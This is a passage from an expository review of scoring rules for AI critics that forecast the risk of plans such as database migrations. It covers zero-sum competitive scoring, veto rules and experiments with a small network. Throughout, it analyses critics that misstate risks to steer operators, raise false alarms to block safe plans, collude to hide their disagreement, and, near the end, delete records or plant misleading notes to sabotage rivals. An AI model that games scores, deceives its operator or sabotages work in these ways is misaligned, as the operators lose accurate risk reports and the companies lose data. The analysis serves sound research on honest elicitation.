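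A critic with a share in the result is also no longer a disinterested forecaster. Suppose the engineers work more carefully after a warning, so that a stated risk of 30% cuts the true risk to 20% and lower stated risks cut it less. A critic with a simple share will state 30% because the company is better off. Boeken and colleagues show that such a critic's interests match the operator's even when its warnings affect the outcome without going through the decision. Its numbers then need not be accurate, though an operator who only wants good migrations may not mind.

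The scheme works less well if the critic has another stake in the decision, for example if its developer also rewards it when projects finish on schedule. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* finds that experts with an interest of their own usually have an incentive to misreport, and proposes compensation rules to deal with this. To design such a rule, an operator would have to know about the critic's other stake.

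### Scoring only the error

The critic steers towards predictable decisions because its expected Brier loss includes the event's unpredictability. Boeken and colleagues therefore propose scoring only the error in the critic's claim. The expected value of this score is zero for an accurate claim about any decision, so a critic gains nothing by pushing the operator from one decision to another.

The operator doesn't know the true risk, so it has to estimate the error from outcomes. Suppose it makes the same decision *n* times under comparable conditions, and a share *s* of the runs lose data. The obvious estimate is (*s* − *r*)², but on average this is too high by *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, because *s* varies by chance. With ten runs, the critic would still be rewarded for predictability, at a tenth of the usual strength. The corrected estimate is

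(*s* − *r*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1)

If three of ten migrations lose data after a claim of 0.40, the formula gives 0.01 − 0.21/9 = −0.013. The estimate can be negative even though a squared error can't, because it must sometimes be negative to be right on average. The incentives depend only on the average, so in principle two runs of a decision are enough. Boeken and colleagues confirmed in simulations with 2 to 46 observations that the formula was unbiased, whereas the obvious estimate became accurate only as the number of observations grew.

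This method requires only that an accurate claim exist, not forecast-invariance. It would therefore also repair the single forecast in the example with gradual precautions, where the error is zero only at the fixed point.

This method gives a critic less reason to be honest about decisions that the operator never takes. In Othman and Sandholm's example, an honest critic has an expected error of zero, but so does one that understates the better plan and describes the worse one accurately. Lying no longer improves the critic's score, but it doesn't lower it either, so the operator has to hope that an indifferent critic tells the truth. Likewise, a false alarm that stops a safe migration doesn't change the critic's expected score. Honesty about every decision is strictly best only if each decision has some chance of being carried out, which again means shipping dangerous plans at random some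 of the time.

The estimate is also noisy. When a claim of 30% is accurate and the estimate uses ten runs, its standard deviation is about 0.03, three times the 0.01 penalty that a claim of 40% should receive. An operator would have to average over many batches of ten runs to tell the two claims apart.

Batches of comparable runs are rare. A company that moves hundreds of customers' databases with the same script may have such batches. Another company could run its plan ten times on copies of the database, but it would then be scoring a forecast of the rehearsal, not of the real migration. Most plans that need a critic are one-off plans, and grouping unlike plans together can reward a critic for ignoring their differences. Suppose that five of ten migrations are safe, the other five each have a 60% risk, and the operator treats all ten as repeats. A critic that states 0 for the safe migrations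 and 0.60 for the others gets an average estimated error of 0.08, while a critic that states 0.30 for all ten gets a better score of −0.01.

The operator is trying to subtract unpredictability that is the same for every critic forecasting the same event, so Hudson removes it without repeats by subtracting other critics' scores.

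## Scoring critics against each other

An operator can remove unpredictability from a critic's score without repeating the migration by subtracting the score of another critic that forecast the same outcome. This works because both critics faced the same unpredictability. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) sets each forecaster's payment relative to the average payment to the others, for uses such as betting among several parties. Hudson applied this to conditional claims in a 2025 AAAI paper and proved that it lets an operator always take its preferred decision, which no symmetric rule for a single critic can guarantee.

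### What the subtraction removes

Let *s*(*r*, *y*) be an ordinary strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, for a stated risk *r* and an outcome *y*. The operator scores only the claims about the decision it took. Critic *i* receives the zero-sum score

*s*(*rᵢ*, *y*) − the average of *s*(*rⱼ*, *y*) over all the other critics *j*

These scores always add up to zero. For two critics A and B, the Brier score and a true risk *p*, critic A expects

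(*r*_B − *p*)² − (*r*_A − *p*)²

The unpredictability *p*(1 − *p*) appears in both critics' losses, so it cancels. If A steers the operator towards a decision with a more predictable outcome, B's ordinary score rises by as much as A's, so A gains nothing. The same holds in the other direction. When a forum reader asked whether critics might try to make the world harder to predict, Hudson replied that this would hurt them all equally and so also cancel.

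Suppose the operator ships a migration if the reported risk is 0.30 or less, and the true risk is 0.35. Critic A reports 0.20 to get the migration shipped, and critic B honestly reports 0.35. The operator uses the lower figure and ships the migration.

| | Data lost (35%) | No loss (65%) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's Brier score | −0.6400 | −0.0400 | −0.2500 |
| B's Brier score | −0.4225 | −0.1225 | −0.2275 |
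| B's zero-sum score | +0.2175 | −0.0825 | +0.0225 |

B expects to win 0.0225 from A, the square of A's error of 0.15. In the earlier scheme with a bonus of 0.25, a lone critic gained 0.02 by stating this risk as 0.30. Against an honest rival, that critic would lose 0.0025 by doing so.

Hudson gives an example from an intensive care unit. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A single predictor scores better if the unit withholds the care, because a 90% risk is more predictable than a 20% risk, so it has a reason to claim that the care would raise the risk above 90%. If a second predictor honestly states 20%, the unit gives the care, and the first predictor's expected Brier score is at least 0.49 worse than the second's.

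### Why honesty about the best option is the only equilibrium

Hudson's main result, Theorem 2, assumes that all the critics know the true risks and that the operator follows what Hudson first called an optimistic decision rule. The operator judges each option only by the most favourable claim any critic has made about it, then takes the option that looks best. The theorem describes equilibria, which are sets of claims where no critic can raise its expected score by changing its own claims while the others keep theirs.

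The proof begins with a lemma that every critic expects a score of zero in any equilibrium. Any critic can expect at least zero by reporting honestly, because no rival can be more accurate than the truth about whichever option the operator takes. The scores add up to zero, so no critic can expect more than zero unless another expects less. Finding one critic that could expect a positive score is therefore enough to rule out a set of claims as an equilibrium.

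Othman and Sandholm's example shows how this works. The better plan has a 0.5 chance of success and the worse plan a 0.25 chance.

Suppose both critics overpraise the worse plan by giving it a 0.6 chance, so the operator takes it. Either critic can correct its claim to 0.25 without changing the decision, because the operator still goes by the other critic's 0.6. A critic that does this expects to earn 0.35² = 0.1225, so overpraising is not an equilibrium.

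Suppose both critics understate the better plan's chance of success as 0.2, so the operator takes the worse plan. Either critic can instead report the true chance, 0.5, which is enough to make the operator switch to the better plan. That critic then expects to gain 0.3² = 0.09 from its rival. Understating the chance raised a lone critic's score, but it fails here because a rival can expose the lie by getting the plan carried out.

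In every remaining equilibrium, all the critics are honest about the better plan and the operator takes it. Nobody scores the claims about the worse plan, so the critics gain nothing from either honesty or lying about it.

However, critics can lie about the alternative only within limits. Suppose the original migration plan has a true risk of 0.10 and an alternative has a true risk of 0.20. If critic B puts the alternative at 0.60, critic A can state 0.09 for it and get it chosen. A's squared error is then 0.0121 and B's is 0.16, so A expects to gain 0.148. Under the Brier score, B is safe from this only if its claim is within about 0.10 of the alternative's true risk, which is the gap between the two plans' true risks. If the alternative's true risk were 0.90, the gap would be 0.80, and B could safely state any risk above 0.10. Hudson notes that the choice of score matters, because under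 the logarithmic score a critic that calls a possible event impossible risks an infinite loss.

He also describes a decision rule that makes honesty strictly best for every option. The operator takes an option the critics disagree about, if there is one, and otherwise takes the best option, so any lie would get tested. But if critics make even slight errors, the operator's choice has nothing to do with what the operator prefers. If one critic put a dangerous plan at 89% and another put it at 90%, the operator would carry it out.

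### Averages, random choices and long lists of options

An operator with two conflicting claims may be unwilling to ignore the worse one. Hudson therefore proves a similar result for an operator that averages the critics' claims about each option and chooses the one with the best average. The result requires the operator's preferences to satisfy the independence axiom, which means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them. Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies it.

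The result for averages covers only two critics. The proof assumes that a single critic can outweigh a rival's false pessimism, but with three or more critics, one may not be able to move the average far enough. The result extends to larger groups if critics can form coalitions, because all the others can then act together against a liar and share the gain.

Even with two critics, the proof assumes that a critic can make the other options look worse as well as make the best one look better. The ship-or-hold case may not allow this. Suppose the operator knows that holding is safe, ignores any claim to the contrary, and ships if the average stated risk is 30% or less. If both critics state 100% for a plan with a true risk of 10%, neither can get it shipped by changing only its own report, because even a claim of 0% lowers the average only to 50%. The false alarm is therefore an equilibrium,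 in which the operator holds the plan and neither critic is scored.

In the paper's preprint, Hudson offers a version that needs no coalitions. The operator usually averages all the claims, but with a small probability it leaves out one critic chosen at random. In the example above, a critic that honestly states 10% now has some chance of being the only one the operator listens to. If that happens, the plan ships and the critic expects to win 0.81 from its rival. The operator can also follow one randomly chosen critic each time. In equilibrium, all the critics agree about the best option, so the operator takes that option whichever critic it follows.

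Choosing randomly among options can also make critics honest about options the operator would not normally take. With a single critic, the operator had to give every decision, however dangerous, some chance of being taken. Hudson shows that with several critics, the operator needs to randomise only among options it would be willing to take if it knew the true risks. Suppose three altered versions of the migration plan have risks of 2%, 3% and 4%, and the original has a risk of 40%. The operator takes the safest version 98% of the time, each of the other two altered versions 1% of the time, and never the original. Critics then do strictly best by making honest claims about the three altered versions, but the operator learns only that the original is too risky to consider.

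This requires the optimistic rule and some conditions on how the operator randomises. A better claim about an option must not reduce that option's chance of being chosen to zero, and a worse claim about it must not reduce another option's chance to zero. Claims about options that the operator has ruled out must not affect the odds among the rest. Hudson also suggests that developers could use the critics' forecasts for plans that nobody carries out to train a model that proposes plans.

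Conditional claims also have to describe the options in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for predictions about each nearby restaurant but not about each dish, so a predictor could still influence what the diner orders. Similarly, if an option is described only as "alter the plan," a critic could still influence which safeguards the company adds. There could be thousands of fully described options, but the operator can search them by repeatedly splitting them in half. At each step, the operator asks what will happen if the search continues within each half, then keeps the better half. For 1,024 versions of a plan, this takes ten comparisons.

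The operator can reduce the search to one comparison. A separate predictor, scored in the ordinary way, forecasts which plan the operator will choose, and the critics compare that plan with the set of all the others. But fewer comparisons make the critics' task harder. To predict what will happen if the operator chooses from a set of 1,023 plans, a critic has to work out which of them the rest of the search would select.

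### Why a fixed baseline does not work

Hudson also proves that if a symmetric scoring rule can be paired with a suitable decision rule whatever the operator's preferences are, it must have the zero-sum form given above, apart from an added term that depends only on the other critics' claims. With several critics, symmetry also requires that relabelling the critics changes nothing. The theorem does not cover a share in the result or the bonus of 0.21 for shipping, because neither is symmetric.

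He concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. This is true of the scores the theorem covers, but a critic's behaviour also depends on how developers train it. Stop-gradient training gives a critic no reward for steering the outcome, even under an ordinary proper score.

A simpler variant would score each critic against a fixed baseline instead of a rival critic. Caspar Oesterheld pointed out, in a comment on the original proposal, that this brings back the critic's preference between decisions. The baseline may be more wrong about one option than another, and a critic scores highest where the baseline is most wrong.

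Suppose the baseline is 0.05 for every plan. An honest critic expects to gain 0.0025 if the operator carries out a plan with a true risk of 0.10, and 0.04 if the true risk is 0.25, so it prefers the riskier plan. Oesterheld added that a critic may have no incentive to correct a baseline that is too optimistic. If a plan has a true risk of 0.35 and the critic reports 0.35, the operator holds the plan and the critic gains nothing. If the critic reports 0.30, the operator carries out the plan and the critic expects to gain 0.3² − 0.05² = 0.0875. A rival critic prevents this because, unlike a baseline, it can correct its own claim.

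### Experiments with a small network

Hudson tested the zero-sum score in a simulated environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated operator with random preferences chose actions by softmax, which gives every action some chance and better-looking actions a higher one. When two forecasts differed, the operator used the more favourable one.

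The models learned to predict the outcomes using the logarithmic score. Hudson deliberately included the effect of each forecast on the operator's choice when he computed the training updates, so that training would reward steering. He then compared three conditions:

- A single model with no correction
- A model scored against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts
- Two different forecasts from one model, each scored against the other

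He got two forecasts from one model by using dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network. According to his closing report on the research-funding site Manifund, this also let him avoid training additional models.

The uncorrected model became the most accurate of the three about the action the operator chose, because it steered the operator towards predictable actions. Its accuracy over all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, at which point the operator's utility levelled off. Under both zero-sum methods, accuracy over all actions and the operator's utility kept rising, and the differences from the uncorrected model were statistically significant. Hudson explains that steering reinforces itself, because the worse a model's forecast for an action is, the more training pushes the model to keep the operator away from that action.

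In a further experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer and tried to train this out of it. He compared the two zero-sum methods, the frozen copy and the dropout pair, with stop-gradient training, which ignored the forecast's effect on the choice. The frozen copy and stop-gradient training gave almost the same results. The dropout pair reduced steering faster and ended with higher accuracy and utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over stop-gradient training but not over the frozen copy. Hudson suspects that small differences between forecasts help because they give the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get its action chosen.

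Training against a frozen copy matches stop-gradient training because, when both forecasts are identical, the difference in their scores is zero for every action. The model then gains nothing by shifting the choice, and the update keeps only the part that improves accuracy. The zero-sum score therefore adds little to stop-gradient training, which developers already have, when the opponent is an identical copy. The dropout result is more interesting, though it comes from a single toy environment.

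The softmax rule also limits what these experiments show, because it gives every action some chance of being chosen, while the main achievement of Theorem 2 is to get honest claims when the operator never takes a bad action on purpose. Hudson ran a check in which only actions with above-median utility could be chosen, and reports no major change. He found the same when he averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, compared more than two forecasts, or trained the model on historical data beforehand.

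None of the models worked with text or reviewed a plan. Hudson calls for tests in more complex environments, especially with real-world data, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published one with language models. Evan Hubinger asked how to build the idea into pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from existing text, and that question is also open. Predictions made during pre-training can't affect anything, and Hudson was not sure that any training of this kind could produce the right behaviour when predictions do affect outcomes. He suggested mixing in examples where a forecast could influence a simple AI decision maker. He saw a risk that a model would learn to avoid steering only in those examples, though he thought this a somewhat unnatural way for it to generalise.

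### When any critic can stop the plan

Safety reviewers rarely follow the most optimistic opinion. A company that pays for several reviews of a risky migration is more likely to use a veto rule and put the migration on hold if any critic objects. Hudson's proof does not cover this rule, and the following derivation, which is not in his papers, shows that the result fails under it.

Suppose the operator ships a plan only if both critics, A and B, state a risk of 0.30 or less. The true risk is 0.10, and both critics know it. If both say 0.40, the operator holds the plan and neither gets a score. If A switches to 0.10, the operator still holds the plan because of B's claim, so A gains nothing and the pair of false alarms is an equilibrium. Honest claims from both critics are also an equilibrium, but a critic that raises a false alarm instead loses nothing.

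| Claims (true risk 0.10) | Optimistic rule | Veto rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both say 0.10 | Ships, both score 0 | Ships, both score 0 |
| A says 0.40, B says 0.10 | Ships, A expects −0.09 | Held, both score 0 |
| Both say 0.40 | Held, but either could gain 0.09 by honesty | Held, and neither can gain |

The optimistic rule lets a rival get a false alarm tested, which nobody can do under a veto. Scott Garrabrant described a similar problem in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. He considered an agent that chooses actions by consulting a logical inductor, an algorithm that sets probabilities through a simulated market of traders. A trader can bet that a good action would be disastrous. The agent then avoids the action, which voids the bet, so the trader loses nothing. Hudson thinks that zero-sum competition could solve this problem too, with minor changes to the theory.

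The veto problem is worse when one critic knows more than the other. Suppose half of all plans have no risk and half have a risk of 0.20. Critic B can tell them apart, while critic A knows only that the average is 0.10. A loses an average of 0.01 to B on each plan that ships. A can avoid this loss by objecting to every plan, and will do so if it maximises its score.

Ignoring a critic at random helps if the critics know the same things. If the operator ignores one of the two critics, chosen at random, in 2% of cases, an honest critic facing a false alarm of 0.40 has a 1% chance of getting the plan shipped and winning 0.09. This incentive is tiny, but it breaks the equilibrium of false alarms. The uninformed critic still prefers to object, because it expects to lose 0.0005 by stating just over 0.30 for every plan and 0.01 by being honest. Honesty would be better for that critic only if the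 operator ignored one of the two critics more than 40% of the time, which is too often for either critic to have a real veto.

The optimistic rule can also lead to a bad decision when only one critic finds a flaw. If critic A finds a flaw that makes the risk 0.60, and critic B misses it and says 0.05, the operator ships. B's expected loss to A is 0.3025, but the company has a 60% chance of losing its data. Hudson's theorem excludes this case by assuming that both critics know the true risk, but a company that could rely on that assumption wouldn't need a second critic.

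### Critics that know different things

Scoring critics against each other keeps a lying critic in check, but it also lets a well-informed critic exploit a mistaken one. Suppose both critics know that the original plan has a risk of 0.10. An alternative has a risk of 0.15, which critic A knows, but critic B believes it is 0.40. If both are honest, the operator takes the original and both score zero. If A instead says 0.09 for the alternative, the operator takes it, and the company carries out the riskier plan. A's squared error is 0.0036 and B's is 0.0625, so A expects to gain the difference, about 0.059.

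Zero-sum scoring doesn't remove a critic's incentive to understate risk if its rival is ignorant. A rival that predicts 50% for everything has a Brier loss of 0.25 whatever happens, so the critic receives 0.25 minus its own loss. This is the same bonus scheme under which a lone critic got plans with risks of up to 40% past a 30% threshold.

Hudson tried to extend the theory to critics with private information but did not succeed. He writes in his report on Manifund that he now thinks such a solution is unlikely without unrealistic assumptions. Part of the difficulty is that the decision carries information. If the operator ships a plan only when some critic has made a reassuring claim, each critic can infer something about what the others know from the fact that the plan ships, and does best by forecasting the risk given that information. Hudson conjectures that if critics repeatedly announced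 their forecasts to each other, they would converge on the best combined estimate, but they could mislead each other in early rounds, as experts can in decision markets.

He considers the problem less urgent if both critics are versions of one model with the same information. But the score compares the copies with each other, so if both put the risk of a bad plan at 0.10 when it is really 0.40, each scores zero and the operator can't detect the error from the scores. If the plan ships, training on the outcome can still correct them, because subtracting a rival's score does not change which direction improves a critic's own claim. If both copies wrongly condemn a safe plan, the operator holds it, and there is no outcome to learn from.

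A copy might also reason that the other copy will make the same claim it does. It would then expect a score of zero from any claim, true or false, so it would have no incentive to be truthful. The theory requires each copy to treat the other's claim as fixed, and Hudson regards getting models to reason this way as an open problem.

Oesterheld suggested a simpler use of two critics that works even if they know different things. One, the adviser, recommends a decision and receives a share of the result. The other, the forecaster, predicts what will happen if the operator follows the recommendation, and an ordinary proper scoring rule scores that prediction. The forecaster can't influence the decision and the adviser isn't scored on accuracy, so neither can improve a forecasting score by influencing the decision.

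Hudson replied that his method does not require the operator to specify what it values. Oesterheld answered that the operator in his own scheme has to value only the outcome that occurs, after seeing it, whereas Hudson's operator has to compare whole forecasts in advance. He worried that critics would learn to produce forecasts that look good to people. Hudson thought it safer for a person to see the full forecast and choose than to leave the choice to a formula that might omit something. Oesterheld conceded one advantage of the zero-sum score, that it also works for operators whose preferences do not follow expected utility.

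Oesterheld's division of labour seems the more practical of the two for a database migration, where the operator can put a rough price on lost data. But it requires the operator to follow the adviser's recommendation. If the adviser recommends shipping and the operator stops the migration because the forecaster put the risk at 60%, the forecaster has a veto and its false alarms again go untested.

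### Collusion, rankings and sabotage

Two critics that share a zero-sum score cannot raise their combined total, which is always zero, but a group within a larger panel can raise its own. In *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) describe how experts with different beliefs can guarantee a better combined Brier score than honest reports would give, by all reporting the average of their beliefs. For example, if A puts the probability that data go missing at 0.20 and B puts it at 0.40, their honest losses add up to 1.00 if data go missing and 0.20 if not. If both report 0.30, the totals are 0.98 and 0.18, so their combined loss is 0.02 lower either way.

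Subtracting other critics' scores does not prevent this. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) shows that such coalitions can also guarantee themselves a profit under competitive scoring rules. Under Hudson's score with a third critic on the panel, A and B would together gain 0.01 at the third critic's expense. The operator would see two matching claims of 30% and would not learn that its critics disagreed.

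Neyman and Roughgarden construct payment rules that prevent a coalition from making a riskless profit. One part of the payment makes the coalition's total depend only on its average report, and the other ensures that any change to that average lowers the total under at least one outcome. However, *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) notes that experts can still collude under their rules to raise everyone's expected reward.

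Critics could also cooperate for reasons outside the score. A pair that wanted to block a company's projects could agree to call every plan dangerous, and each would score zero. Under the optimistic rule, either could earn points by breaking the agreement, but this deters only critics that care about points. One commenter on the original proposal argued that successful training would remove most such collusion, since it corrects critics that pass up points. That argument is weaker for critics that cooperate only after training ends.

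The operator also has to reward critics for the difference between their scores, not for their rank. *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters* finds that forecasters who want to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. Suppose both critics believe the risk of data loss is 0.30, and B says so. If A says 0.29, A is closer to the outcome whenever no data are lost, so A expects to beat B 70% of the time. Under the zero-sum score, A would expect to lose 0.0001 by doing this. An operator that keeps whichever critic wins most often, or a developer that copies the winner, therefore brings back an incentive to misstate risks.

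All of this assumes that a critic can only make claims. A participant in the forum discussion asked about a forecaster that could bribe a presidential candidate to drop out and then bet on his opponent. Hudson agreed that forecasters with such powers could act to make their own predictions more accurate, but replied that by default predictive models can only make predictions.

Developers often give AI agents access to files and tools, and a critic might need them to inspect a migration properly. Suppose the operator ships after critic A says 0.10 and critic B says 0.60. If B can delete a record without anyone noticing, it can turn an expected loss of 0.25 into a certain gain of 0.81 − 0.16 = 0.65. The plain Brier score would also give a critic a reason to delete the record. The zero-sum score adds a reason to interfere with rivals, such as by planting a misleading note in files they will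 read, because each point a rival loses raises the critic's own score. The increase is a full point with two critics, and one point divided by the number of other critics in a larger panel.
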